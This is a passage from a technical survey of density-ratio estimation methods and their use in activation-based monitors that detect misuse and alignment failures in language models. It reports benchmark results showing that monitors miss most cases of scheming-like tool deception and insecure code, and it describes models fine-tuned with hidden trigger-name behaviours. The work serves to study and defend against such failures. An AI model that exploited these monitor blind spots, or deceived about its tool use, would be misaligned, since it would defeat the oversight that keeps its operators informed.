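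uLSIF is fast because it only has to solve a small linear system. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which normally means refitting the model once for every omitted sample, also has an exact formula. Kanamori and colleagues used it to choose both σ and λ, and the whole procedure ran about five times faster than logistic regression with the same grid of candidate settings. The small system depends on limiting the number of centres. A later version, in Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama (2011), *Statistical analysis of kernel-based least-squares density-ratio estimation*, places a kernel on every sample and solves for one unknown per reference sample. For the 807,337 harmless chunks in the cyber-misuse training set, that matrix would have about 650 billion entries.

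### Kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching (KMM), which dates from 2007, gives each reference point a weight instead of fitting a function. The weights are chosen so that the weighted reference sample has the same moments (mean, variance and so on) as the target sample. Suppose the reference sample consists of the values −1 and 1, and the target mean is 0.5. Weights of 0.5 and 1.5 average to 1 and move the reference mean to (−0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 0.5.

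In larger samples, many sets of weights can match the mean, so matching the mean alone does not determine the ratio. A Gaussian kernel matches all the moments at once. The weights then solve a quadratic programme that keeps their mean within a tolerance ε of 1 and each weight between 0 and a ceiling B.

Plain KMM produces weights only for the existing reference samples. It can reweight old data but can't score a new activation, so it can't serve as a monitor. KMM is also hard to tune. The review by Sugiyama and colleagues describes a variant that learns a function, but cross-validation can't choose the kernel width there either, because the width defines which mismatch the method measures. Users commonly set the width σ to the median distance between samples, a rule with no strong justification.

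KMM and least squares are nevertheless closely related. Kanamori and colleagues proved that the KMM loss is half the squared length of the gradient of the least-squares loss. Least squares minimizes its loss directly, while KMM drives the gradient of that loss toward zero.

### One formula for all of them

Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, showed that these methods and logistic regression are special cases of one procedure. Take any convex function f, and draw the tangent to its curve at the estimate t. The Bregman divergence is the height of the curve above that tangent at the true value t*:

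f(t*) − f(t) − f′(t)(t* − t).

For a strictly convex f, it is zero only when the estimate is correct. Now replace t* with the true ratio and t with the model, and average over the reference distribution. The only term that mixes the two is E_q[f′(r̂)r], which equals E_p[f′(r̂)]. Apart from a constant, the loss is therefore

E_q[f′(r̂)r̂ − f(r̂)] − E_p[f′(r̂)],

and samples can estimate both averages. Choosing f chooses the method. The last column of the table compares how heavily each loss penalises the same relative error, an estimate 10% too low, when the true ratio is 55 and when it is 1.

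| Method | f(t) | Loss, up to constants | Penalty at 55 relative to penalty at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSIF, uLSIF | (t − 1)²/2 | ½E_q[r̂²] − E_p[r̂] | 3,025 |
| KLIEP | t log t − t | E_q[r̂] − E_p[log r̂] | 55 |
| Logistic regression, equal class weights | t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t) | E_q[log(1 + r̂)] + E_p[log(1 + 1/r̂)] | 2 |

KLIEP's constraint fixes E_q[r̂] at 1, which leaves only the mean log ratio to maximise.

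Every loss in the table has its minimum at the true ratio, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the choice of loss wouldn't matter. In practice, it determines how much each error counts. A least-squares fit depends mostly on the few points with very large ratios. Logistic regression penalizes a 10% error about equally at any ratio well above 1, which suits a monitor that uses log ratios, since its alarm thresholds usually lie in that range. The penalty for the same error is much smaller at ratios near zero, and at 0.01 it is about a fiftieth of the penalty at 1.

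The losses also differ in how sensitive they are to mislabelled examples. The derivative of the loss with respect to r̂ measures how strongly an example pushes the estimate up or down. If a harmful request slips into the benign sample at a point where the estimated ratio is 55, the downward push is 55 for least squares, 1 for KLIEP and 0.02 for the logistic loss. If a benign request is wrongly labelled harmful at an estimated ratio of 0.01, the upward push is 1 for least squares but about 100 for the other two. Least squares is therefore vulnerable to undetected attacks in "trusted" traffic, and KLIEP to innocent requests in the harmful set. A linear probe trained with the logistic loss avoids both extremes because it models the log ratio, on which the push of one example never exceeds 1. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori also used the power divergence, another member of the Bregman family, to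 derive a ratio estimator designed to be robust.

According to the review by Sugiyama and colleagues, logistic regression is more accurate than KLIEP when both densities belong to the assumed family (an exponential family, such as the normal distributions), and less accurate when they don't. They prefer KLIEP on the grounds that real models are always somewhat wrong. This theoretical result applies to large samples and a fixed number of parameters, so it may not hold for the many probes that have thousands of weights and few harmful examples.

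### The relative ratio

A plain ratio can grow without limit, as e^(2x − 2) does in the worked example. The theory of Kanamori and colleagues excludes such cases because every function in their Gaussian-kernel model is bounded.

A kernel model's estimate falls to zero far from all its centres, which in practice is a worse problem for a monitor than slow convergence. At x = 10 the true ratio is about 66 million, but a model with σ = 1 and its outermost centre at 4.5 would estimate it as practically zero. The monitor would then treat a highly suspicious activation as safe.

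Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, proposed a bounded alternative. They mix some of the target into the denominator:

r_α(x) = p(x) / [αp(x) + (1 − α)q(x)] = r(x) / [αr(x) + 1 − α], with 0 ≤ α < 1.

For α above zero, the relative ratio cannot exceed 1/α. It also rises whenever the plain ratio rises, so a perfectly estimated relative ratio would rank every case in the same order and give an equally good monitor. When α equals the share of target examples in a classifier's training pool, the relative ratio is c(x)/π from *BORE*, which is twice the classifier's output if the classes are balanced.

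Their estimator, RuLSIF, differs from uLSIF only in the entries of H, which become α times the mean over target samples plus (1 − α) times the mean over reference samples. Yamada and colleagues tested it on pairs of one-dimensional distributions with 300 samples from each, using α = 0, 0.5 and 0.95. The estimates tended to improve as α increased, because the true function became smoother. When α is close to 1, however, the ratio is close to 1 almost everywhere and carries little information.

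Boundedness is a drawback at the top of the scale, where alarm thresholds are. The plain ratios in this table, other than 1, are the thresholds for false-positive rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1% in the worked example.

| Plain ratio | Relative ratio, α = 0.1 | Relative ratio, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.57 |
| 14 | 6.1 | 1.87 |
| 65 | 8.8 | 1.97 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 |

At α = 0.5, the 1% and 0.1% thresholds differ by only 0.10. An estimate 0.05 too low would turn a plain ratio of 65 into one of 24. The ranking is sure to match the plain ratio's only when the function is exact, and estimation error can easily reorder the cases that matter most. A smaller α spreads the highest values further apart but makes the function harder to estimate.

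The relative ratio is a more natural choice for comparing whole populations, such as this week's traffic and that of a trusted month. *Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2012) uses RuLSIF this way to find when the behaviour of a time series changes.

Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, replaced the kernels with a neural network and fixed α at 0.5. They wanted to find where an image generator's output differs from real images. In one test, they trained the same four-layer network to estimate either the plain or the relative ratio from 1,000 draws from each of two normal distributions. When the means were 8 apart, the relative version estimated the distance between the distributions to be almost exactly its theoretical maximum, which is correct for samples that barely overlap, while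 the plain version greatly underestimated it. But the relative estimate was still wrong where data were sparse, because networks of this type extrapolate linearly beyond their training points.

### How neural networks exploit the loss

Neural networks don't have the kernel model's problem of fading to zero, but they are flexible enough to lower the losses by memorising the training samples. In the least-squares loss, the term −E_p[r̂] rewards high outputs on target samples, and the loss penalises high outputs only on reference samples. A network that can tell the individual training examples apart can output 1,000 on every target sample and 0 on every reference sample, which gives a loss of −1,000. The true ratio in the worked example has an expected loss of only −27, so training would favour the memorised answer, and larger outputs on the target samples would lower the loss without limit.

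Kato and Teshima (2020) call this train-loss hacking in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, and they observed it even when the true ratio was not especially large. It also happens with KLIEP's loss if nothing enforces its constraint beyond the training samples. The logistic loss can't fall below zero, but a network can still drive it towards zero by pushing its ratios towards infinity on target samples. Capping the output doesn't prevent this, since the network tends to output the cap on every target sample.

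Their correction starts from an assumed upper limit on the true ratio. Choose a constant C smaller than 1 divided by that limit. Then q(x) − Cp(x) is never negative, and neither is ½E_q[r̂²] − (C/2)E_p[r̂²], whatever the model. On the training samples this difference can turn negative, which is a sign that the network is fitting the two samples separately. The corrected loss replaces it with zero whenever that happens:

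−mean_p[r̂ − (C/2)r̂²] + max(0, ½mean_q[r̂²] − (C/2)mean_p[r̂²]).

As long as the second part is positive, the C terms cancel and this is the ordinary least-squares loss. When the second part is zero, only the first part remains, and its minimum is −1/(2C), at r̂ = 1/C. With C = 0.01, the loss can't fall below −50, and an output of 1,000 on every target sample now gives a loss of +4,000.

The correction limits memorisation but does not rule it out. A network that outputs exactly 100 on every target sample and 0 on every reference sample would still reach the floor of −50, which is lower than the true ratio's −27. For practical use, Kato and Teshima therefore recommend an additional step that updates the network in the direction that raises the difference whenever it turns negative. They report that C does not need precise tuning, though a value far too small hurts accuracy. The correction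 also assumes that the ratio has an upper limit. The plain ratio of two shifted normal distributions has no such limit, but the relative ratio is at most 1/α by definition.

A simpler remedy is to stop training when the loss on held-out data stops improving. *Bounds on L_p Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions* (Kitazawa, 2024) describes this as the common practice and bases its error bounds on it.

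### Comparisons in 1 to 21 dimensions

The comparisons that established KLIEP and uLSIF used far fewer dimensions than language models do. In both papers, the main test drew 1,000 target samples and 100 reference samples from normal distributions in 1 to 20 dimensions, with means that differed by 1 in a single coordinate. Estimating the two densities separately became much less accurate as dimensions were added, while the direct methods held up well.

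The ranking among the direct methods is less certain. Sugiyama and colleagues found KLIEP significantly more accurate than logistic regression. When Kanamori and colleagues repeated the test two years later, logistic regression was the best existing method and uLSIF roughly equalled it. They attribute logistic regression's improvement to a penalty on the weights, which the earlier version lacked, so regularisation apparently mattered more than the choice of loss.

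Two features of this test limit what a monitor designer can learn from it. First, the distributions overlap heavily, with a KL divergence of only 0.5 nats at every dimensionality tried. The true log ratio is x₁ − ½, so a linear probe could represent it exactly, but the logistic regression in the comparison used Gaussian kernels as its features. Second, the error measure rescales the estimates to add up to 1 before comparing them with the truth, so a method whose ratios were all ten times too small would get a perfect score.

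Sugiyama and colleagues also used the ratios to reweight training data on nine standard datasets with 7 to 21 features. Relative to no reweighting, KLIEP reduced the average prediction error by 6%, while logistic regression increased it by 6% and separate density estimation by 7%. KMM has no method for tuning its kernel width, and its error ranged from 2% lower to 20% higher depending on that width. The differences between KLIEP and the other methods were small compared with the variation between runs.

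Researchers have applied neural estimators in higher dimensions. Kitazawa tested two losses from the same broad family in 50, 100 and 200 dimensions, with the KL divergence fixed at 3 nats, and the errors of both grew with dimension. Xu and colleagues used their relative ratio on unprocessed 64 by 64 pixel face images, which have more values than most activations, but nobody knows the true ratio for such images.

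### Gaussian kernels in thousands of dimensions

A Gaussian kernel depends only on the distance between two points, and in thousands of dimensions nearly all distances are similar. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent coordinates, each with variance 1. The squared distance between two random activations averages 8,192, with a standard deviation of 181. If σ equals the typical distance, as under the median rule, almost every kernel value is between 0.59 and 0.62. If σ is 10, a typical value is about 10⁻¹⁸, so each kernel is effectively zero at nearly every point other than its own centre. In 10 dimensions, the median rule gives values that commonly range from about 0.5 to 0.75.

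If harmful activations differ from benign ones by 2 in one coordinate, as in the worked example, that coordinate alone gives an AUROC of 0.92. But on average, harmful activations are only 4 units of squared distance closer to the harmful centres than benign ones are. Random variation in the other coordinates changes an activation's average squared distance to the centres by about 90 units. An equally weighted sum of 100 wide kernels therefore gives an AUROC of about 0.51, barely better than chance. Other non-negative weights help little, because every kernel contains the same irrelevant variation in the activation's length. Cancelling that variation would take coefficients of both signs, but KLIEP does not allow negative coefficients and uLSIF sets them to zero.

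Real activations have strongly correlated coordinates, so they behave as if they had fewer dimensions, and the problem should be less severe than in this calculation. Reducing the dimension first would also help, if it keeps the directions that matter. Sugiyama and colleagues recommend in their review estimating the ratio only in a subspace where the two densities differ. *TrajGuard* and the cyber-misuse probe both compress activations to 64 numbers, though neither applies KLIEP or uLSIF to them. The other option is to keep the loss and discard the kernels, as log-linear KLIEP does.

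A literature search found no test of KLIEP or uLSIF on the activations of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The closest match, from robotics, is *Domain-Adaptive Communication-Rate Optimization for Sim-to-Real Humanoid-Robot Wireless XR Teleoperation* (2026), which fits both methods to the internal representations of a frozen neural encoder to estimate the ratio of real to simulated data. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) uses the Bregman framework to train language models on human preferences, with the logistic loss chosen for its simplicity. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) notes that classical methods typically require a separate estimator for every pair of distributions. With any of the methods above, a monitor that covered five categories of harm at three layers would therefore need 15 estimators.

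## Detecting unfamiliar activations without examples of harm

The estimators described so far need samples from both distributions. For a kind of misuse or misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet, a developer has only benign traffic, sampled from the reference distribution q. The test from the Neyman–Pearson lemma still uses a ratio, so the developer needs a substitute for the missing numerator. The usual candidates are a uniform distribution, a broad background distribution and a batch of recent, unlabelled traffic.

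### Scoring by density alone

The simplest detector fits a distribution to benign activations and flags whatever is improbable under it. If the fit is a normal distribution in d dimensions with mean μ and covariance Σ, the log density is

log q(x) = −½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) − ½ log det Σ − (d/2) log 2π.

Only the first term depends on x, and it is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance. Flagging large distances is therefore the same as flagging low densities.

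This detector implicitly uses a density ratio whose numerator, p(x), is a constant c. The log ratio is then log c − log q(x), which for a normal reference is half the squared distance plus a constant. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, point out that a density threshold is therefore the optimal test when the unfamiliar cases are uniformly distributed. They also warn that it can perform arbitrarily badly when those cases are far from uniform and overlap with the benign ones.

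In the worked example, where benign activations follow N(0,1) and harmful ones N(2,1), not knowing the harmful distribution reduces detection modestly. At a 1% false-positive rate, a density test flags values beyond 2.58 in either direction and catches 28% of harmful cases, while a test using the true ratio catches 37%. If harmful activations followed N(−2,1) instead, the density test would still catch 28%, but the same ratio test would catch almost none because it flags only high values.

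Without examples of harm, recall falls steeply as dimension increases, for the same reason that Gaussian kernels fail in high dimensions. If activations have 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1 and harmful ones are shifted by 2 in only one coordinate, random variation in the others obscures the shift. Even a detector with exactly the right mean and covariance then has a recall of only 1.1% at a 1% false-positive rate.

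### Densities depend on the coordinates

A density measures probability per unit of volume, so stretching part of the space lowers the density there. If an invertible function f maps x to new coordinates, the density at f(x) is the original density q(x) divided by the factor by which f expands volume around x.

For instance, we could replace each activation in the worked example with its percentile among benign activations. In the original coordinates, the benign density at x = 0 is 90 times the density at x = 3. In percentiles, benign activations are uniform between 0 and 1, so both points have a density of 1 and a density detector gives them the same score. The true ratio of harmful to benign density doesn't change, because the new coordinates multiply both densities at a given point by the same factor. At x = 3, the harmful density in the new coordinates is 55 and the benign density is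 1, so the ratio is still 55.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that the problem is general. For nearly any distribution, an invertible change of coordinates can give each point any density we choose. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

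Their pixel example needs no contrived transformation. Nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black, and about one in 1,000 is white. A viewer would see the white pixels as the anomalies, but the black pixels are spread over 1,000 times as much colour space, so both groups have the same density. A density detector therefore flags only a particular dark grey.

Linear changes of coordinates do not affect which activations look rare, because they multiply every density by the same constant and leave the Mahalanobis distance unchanged. But networks transform activations nonlinearly from layer to layer, so which activations look rare can depend on the layer a developer reads, or on whether the developer normalises them first. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) describes a similar failure with two overlapping normal distributions.

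Le Lan and Dinh favour ratio methods for this reason, but add that a ratio needs an explicit guess about how the anomalies are distributed.

### Measuring against a broad background

One such guess is that unfamiliar activations resemble activations in general more than they resemble the reference. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, applied it to classifiers, whose training data fall into known classes. They fit a normal distribution to the network's features for each class k, with a covariance shared by all classes, and one more to all the training data together. The relative Mahalanobis distance is

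min over k of [d²(class k) − d²],

where each d² is a squared Mahalanobis distance. As in *TrajGuard*, the difference is twice a log ratio plus a constant. Here the ratio is the background density divided by the density of class k, so a high score means that the input fits the background better than it fits any class.

The subtraction removes directions that carry no information. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, if the background has variance 10 in the coordinate that matters and variance 1 in the rest, the other 4,095 coordinates contribute equally to both distances and cancel. This leaves 0.9 times the square of the coordinate that matters, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate goes back up from 1.1% to 28%. The result depends on a fortunate choice of background, because one that varied widely in the wrong coordinates would not help.

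Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in an image classifier trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-100 when they tested it on pictures from CIFAR-10, a similar set. The unfamiliar pictures stood out in the 120 directions with the most variance. In the remaining directions they looked like the familiar ones, but these directions made up a large part of the total distance. Subtracting the background raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81.

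Ren and colleagues' closest test to a language-model monitor used BERT, a small transformer from 2018, to recognise user requests outside a set of known intents. Without further training of BERT, switching from the plain to the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning on the known intents, the relative distance no longer had an advantage, scoring 0.976 against 0.979 for the plain distance. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative directions. If so, a background should help most with the activations of a general-purpose model, which represent far more than any one monitor needs.

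### Comparing trusted traffic with a mixed batch

A developer can also use recent traffic as the numerator instead of guessing. This traffic is unlabelled and mostly benign, but it includes anything new that has arrived. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2012) call this comparison inlier-based outlier detection, since the trusted set contains only ordinary cases (inliers). Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama note in *Efficient Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Non-stationarity Adaptation and Outlier Detection* that the ratio is close to 1 for ordinary cases and far from 1 for outliers. Any direct method, such as uLSIF or a classifier, can estimate the ratio.

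Scott and Blanchard showed why a contaminated batch is good enough. If a share ε of the batch is new and follows p, while the rest follows q, the density of the batch is m(x) = (1 − ε)q(x) + εp(x). Dividing by q(x) gives

m(x)/q(x) = (1 − ε) + ε p(x)/q(x).

The right-hand side rises whenever p(x)/q(x) rises. A threshold on the ratio of batch to trusted traffic therefore gives the same tests as a threshold on p(x)/q(x), with the same optimality, for any p. The developer doesn't need to know ε, as long as it is above zero.

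This approach can find harmful requests whose activations look ordinary. A single request to wipe a billing ledger may fall where benign activations are dense, so a density detector would not flag it. Several hundred such requests in a week would make that region denser than it was in the trusted period. The developer can then use the fitted ratio to score individual new requests.

Harmful activations become harder to detect as ε shrinks. At x = 3 in the worked example, p(x)/q(x) is 55. If 1% of the batch is harmful, the ratio of batch to trusted traffic there is 1.54. If 0.1% is harmful, the ratio is 1.05, and the estimator has to detect a 5% excess in a region that contains fewer than one in 700 benign activations. Scott and Blanchard's error bound contains the factor 1/ε. With ε at 0.1% and the same false-positive rate, a detector that flags 0.05 percentage points less of the batch than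 the best possible detector has recall 50 percentage points lower.

When ε is zero, the two distributions are identical and the classifier's output can be arbitrary. Scott and Blanchard suggest mixing a few uniformly distributed artificial points into the batch. If the batch contains no novelties, these points dominate the comparison and the method falls back on a density test; otherwise the real novelties outweigh them.

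A harder problem for a safety monitor is that p covers everything new in the batch. If a new customer accounts for 5% of traffic and an attack for 0.1%, the estimator mostly learns to recognise the customer's traffic.

### Held-out failures of language models

The most direct test of these ideas on language models is MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Existing safety classifiers have already trained on most known kinds of failure, so it is hard to test them on an unknown one. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on a narrow set of about 85,000 conversations, labelled safe or unsafe, that excluded seven kinds of failure.

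Their guard model is a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations. They combined it with a Mahalanobis distance, computed from the guard model's final-layer activation at the last token, with the mean and covariance fitted to safe training conversations. Another detector used perplexity, which measures how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. The combined score is the guard model's score plus λ times the detector's score. They used no held-out failures to choose λ, which is as large as possible without reducing recall on familiar unsafe conversations.

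The table gives recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Test set | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
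| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven held-out failures | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight test sets | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The average gain on the held-out failures is small, at seven or eight points, and comes mostly from jailbreaks and scheming. No method, including several not in the table, reached 20% on insecure code or on either kind of deception about tools. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the guard model averaged 33.7% over all eight test sets, and no combination improved on that by more than 2.3 points.

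The detectors fail on these categories for different reasons. Perplexity averages over all tokens, and only a few are surprising when the assistant lies about a tool. Feng and colleagues projected the activations of a larger guard model, based on Qwen2.5 32B, onto their main directions of variation. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Conversations with sycophancy or controlling behaviour fell along the same line, so the distance added little to what the guard model already measured. Tool deception and insecure code lay further away and gained the most in relative terms, but they started near zero.

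The way the scores are combined may also reduce recall. The guard model's score is roughly the log ratio of known harm to safe conversations, and the squared distance is the log ratio of a uniform distribution to safe conversations. If failures can be known or new, the numerator is a mixture of the known-harm and uniform distributions, so the correct ratio is a weighted sum of the two ratios, not of their logarithms. The log of that sum behaves much like the larger of the two scores, so a high score from either detector is enough to flag a conversation.

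False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, which was absent from the training set. The guard model flagged none of them on its own, but flagged 98.4% once the Mahalanobis distance was added. The nominal false-positive rate of 1% therefore holds only for traffic that resembles the reference set. If 1% of a service's users wrote in Swahili, its overall false-positive rate would almost double.

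Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set cut the rate to 7.6% and left average recall over the eight test sets at 44.8%. This fix is easy once someone has noticed the problem, but each new language, file format or customer could require another, and a model update can shift benign activations too. Perplexity offered a better trade-off here. On its own, it raised the guard model's average over the same eight sets by 4.3 points, compared with 6 for the Mahalanobis distance, but it flagged only 10.9% of the Swahili conversations.

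Training on more kinds of harm is an alternative to anomaly detection, but it helped with some failures much more than others. Guard models trained on six of the seven held-out failures and tested on the remaining one caught 82% of scheming conversations, up from 37%, but only 2% of insecure code.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection on "quirky" models

In MOOD, the failure is visible in the conversation. Mechanistic anomaly detection is instead meant for cases where the output may look fine but the model produced it in an unusual way, which could leave traces in the activations.

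*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested this on language models fine-tuned to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, the model accepted a sum for Bob if its first digit was one too high. The detector fitted a normal distribution to the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then used the Mahalanobis distance to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's. With the better probes, the AUROC averaged about 0.94 to 0.95.

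Part of that success may have come from the names. A detector that has seen only "Alice" can flag "Bob" simply because the word is new. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 of each type. They fitted detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-type names, then tested them on hard questions with names the detectors had not seen. Detection became harder on most tasks, often by a wide margin.

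They tested many detectors on ten tasks, five on arithmetic and five on other subjects, such as city populations and the sentiment of reviews. The table shows average AUROCs for detectors that use activations. The local outlier factor compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours.

| Detector | Data besides the trusted set | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
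|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | None | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor | None | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Ratio of two fitted normal distributions | Unlabelled test batch | 0.828 | Not reported |
| Quantum entropy | Unlabelled test batch | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The ratio in the third row compares trusted data with a mixed batch, but Johnston and colleagues computed it by fitting two densities and dividing one by the other, the approach that direct estimators were designed to avoid. The ratio barely improved on the plain distance. Quantum entropy made better use of the batch. It rescales the batch by the trusted covariance, finds which of thousands of directions has the most excess variance, and gives extra weight to distance in that direction. The tests favoured both methods because anomalies were more common in the batch than they would be in real traffic.

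The averages hide large differences between tasks. On arithmetic, the mean AUROC across detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On the other five tasks, Llama's detectors were close to chance, with means between 0.42 and 0.53. On three of these, Llama had not properly learned to treat the two types of name differently, so there was little to detect. On the remaining two, populations and sentiment, it had learned to do so, but the detectors still failed.

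The results on one of the tasks, a set of science questions, support the same conclusion as the Swahili test. More than 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so normal and anomalous cases both looked unfamiliar. Mistral's mean AUROC was 0.52.

Trying more detectors is unlikely to solve this. Results for the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. Johnston and colleagues also dropped a simplified relative Mahalanobis distance after it did worse than the plain one in preliminary experiments, so the gains that Ren and colleagues found do not always carry over. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful where stakes are low. They report only AUROC, which does not show how many anomalies the detectors would catch at a false-positive rate of 1%.

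A more recent approach replaces the density with a second model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations at every layer on trusted text. Nothing in that text triggers the hidden behaviour, so the reference model has no opportunity to learn it. A large difference between the two models' activations on a new prompt then suggests that the suspect model is doing something it did not do on trusted text. Benign drift should matter less than it does for a density, because the reference model also processes the new prompt. However, the method has to run a second full model on every prompt, so it loses the compute savings of reading activations.

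### Generative models of activations

A normal distribution describes a language model's activations only crudely, so a better density model might be an improvement. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators, on one billion activations each. These came from the middle layers of two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, as they read web text. In training, each activation z is mixed with random noise e to give (1 − t)z + te, for some t between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict e − z. The trained network can then generate a new activation by starting from pure noise and subtracting a small multiple of its prediction at each step.

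The generated activations are hard to tell from real ones by the measures Luo and colleagues used. After about 20 steps, the two sets overlap in a plot of their two main directions of variation. For the smaller Llama model, the Fréchet distance between them (lower is better) was 0.53, compared with 0.22 between two sets of real activations. But the Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so a normal distribution with the right mean and covariance would also score well. Neither check shows how accurate the generative model is about rare activations, which are the ones an anomaly detector has to classify.

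A stricter check replaced the larger Llama model's activations with versions that the diffusion model had partly noised and then restored. This raised the language model's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for breaking activations into interpretable features. Each 60-fold increase in training compute halved the gap between the diffusion model's own loss and its estimated minimum.

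Luo and colleagues suggest that a high diffusion loss might flag unusual activations, as researchers have used the loss of image models to measure how typical an image is, but they did not test this. The closest available evidence is discouraging. Johnston and colleagues trained a normalizing flow, a network that computes densities through an invertible transformation, on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B from before its quirky fine-tuning. Scoring activations by the flow's density gave a mean AUROC of 0.581, while scoring them by the Mahalanobis distance on the flow's outputs gave 0.737.

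A diffusion model of web-text activations may be more useful as the background in a ratio. A developer could train a second one on activations from trusted traffic and score each activation by the difference between the two models' losses. Ren and colleagues tried the equivalent with normalizing flows on their image task, where subtracting the background raised the AUROC from 0.761 to 0.783. However, this monitor would need a lot of compute. The diffusion model for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 3.4 billion parameters, and scoring each token would require at least one pass through each of two such networks.

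## Why many dimensions and well-separated data make ratios hard to estimate

Examples from both distributions may not be enough to get a usable ratio. Activations have thousands of coordinates, and differences too small to notice in any one of them can add up to a gap between the distributions that contains almost no examples, even though the ratio depends on how the distributions behave there. Having many coordinates also makes the ratio hard to estimate when there is no gap, because a linear probe can separate almost any two small samples. *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) treats high dimension and wide gaps as distinct problems, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with the other.

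### Small differences in 4,096 coordinates

Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent coordinates with variance 1, and harmful activations average 0.1 higher than benign ones in every coordinate. A single coordinate is almost useless for telling them apart, with an AUROC of 0.53. But each coordinate adds 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats to the KL divergence, for a total of 20.48 nats. The centres of the two distributions are 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4 standard deviations apart.

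Only the position z along the line between the centres matters. On that line benign activations follow N(0,1) and harmful ones N(6.4,1), so

log r = 6.4z − 20.48.

The densities cross at the midpoint, z = 3.2. The best possible classifier has its boundary there and errs about 7 times in 10,000.

This accuracy makes the ratio hard to learn. Among 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign training examples, only one or two land on the wrong side of the crossing, so the sample gives very little information about how steeply the ratio changes there. Doubling every log ratio would change no classifications and would raise the average logistic loss only from 0.0020 to 0.0027, compared with 0.69 for a classifier that always outputs 0.5. Yet for a typical harmful activation, it would change the ratio from about 800 million to 6 × 10¹⁷. A gap like this, where a classifier makes almost no errors but estimates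 the ratio badly, is called a density chasm.

Linear discriminant analysis could estimate the slope from the centres and spread of the two samples, without any examples near the crossing. The estimate would depend on the assumption that both distributions stay normal far from their centres, which the samples can't confirm.

### The chasm in one dimension

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann named the density chasm in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) and showed that it can occur in one dimension, even when the model can represent the true ratio. They estimated the ratio of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10⁻⁶ to N(0,1). The true log ratio is 13.8 − (5 × 10¹¹)x². They supplied the constant, so the classifier had to learn only the coefficient of x², and a grid search could find the best value. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, the estimate was still far from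 the true value.

This happens because the densities cross about 5 millionths away from zero, while the reference sample nearest to zero is typically about 125 millionths away. You can't tell from the samples where in that gap the ratio should drop from a million to below 1. It would take about 240,000 reference samples to expect one between the crossing points.

Collecting more data is inefficient. Rhodes and colleagues found that the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially. They saw the same failure with two other losses, including KLIEP. In their experience, a classifier usually estimates the ratio well when the KL divergence is below about 20 nats, and often very badly above that. This threshold is a rule of thumb, since in their one-dimensional example the classifier fails at only 13.3 nats because the two distributions have extremely different widths.

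### Fewer examples than coordinates

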